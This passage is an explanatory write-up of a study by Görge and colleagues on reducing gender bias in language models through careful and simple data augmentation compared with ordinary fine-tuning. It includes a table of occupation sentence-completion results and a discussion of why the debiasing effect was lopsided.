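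Across all three models and four bias benchmarks, careful augmentation beat the untouched model in 9 of 12 comparisons but beat ordinary fine-tuning in only 4. Görge and colleagues note that many earlier studies used only the untouched model as a baseline. Some of the improvements those studies credited to debiasing may therefore come from fine-tuning itself.

The experiment is weaker evidence that debiased text has no effect, because the fine-tuning text was tiny compared with the models' original training text and each figure comes from a single training run. Models trained on balanced text from the start might behave differently.

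### Completing sentences about occupations

Görge and colleagues also designed a test that is closer to what augmentation changes. The models completed openings such as "The nurse is a" for ten stereotypically female and ten stereotypically male occupations, 100 times each. Converting the published scores into percentages gives the female share of the gendered words in the completions:

| Model and occupations | No fine-tuning | Original text | Simple augmentation | Careful augmentation |
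|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, female stereotype | 78% | 85% | 98% | 95% |
| 0.6 billion, male stereotype | 36% | 29% | 85% | 65% |
| 1 billion, female stereotype | 73% | 72% | 88% | 87% |
| 1 billion, male stereotype | 25% | 19% | 59% | 51% |
| 8 billion, female stereotype | 71% | 60% | 85% | 74% |
| 8 billion, male stereotype | 21% | 20% | 64% | 47% |

Here the debiased text had a clear effect that ordinary fine-tuning lacked. After careful augmentation, the two larger models completed sentences about male-dominated occupations with nearly equal numbers of male and female words. But for female-dominated occupations, all three models ended up further from balance than before any fine-tuning.

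Much of the change is a general shift towards female words. This shift was larger with simple augmentation, as expected if that text had a female majority. The gap between the two kinds of occupation measures the stereotype better. In the largest model, this gap was 50 percentage points at first, 40 after ordinary fine-tuning and 27 after careful augmentation, so the stereotype weakened. In the smallest model, the shares for female-dominated occupations were so close to 100% that the gap means little.

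Görge and colleagues attribute the lopsided result partly to swapping words in only one direction. The swaps added female engineers to their text but no male nurses, so nothing in it contradicted the stereotypes about women that the models had already learned. Fine-tuning the same models on text swapped in both directions would test this explanation.
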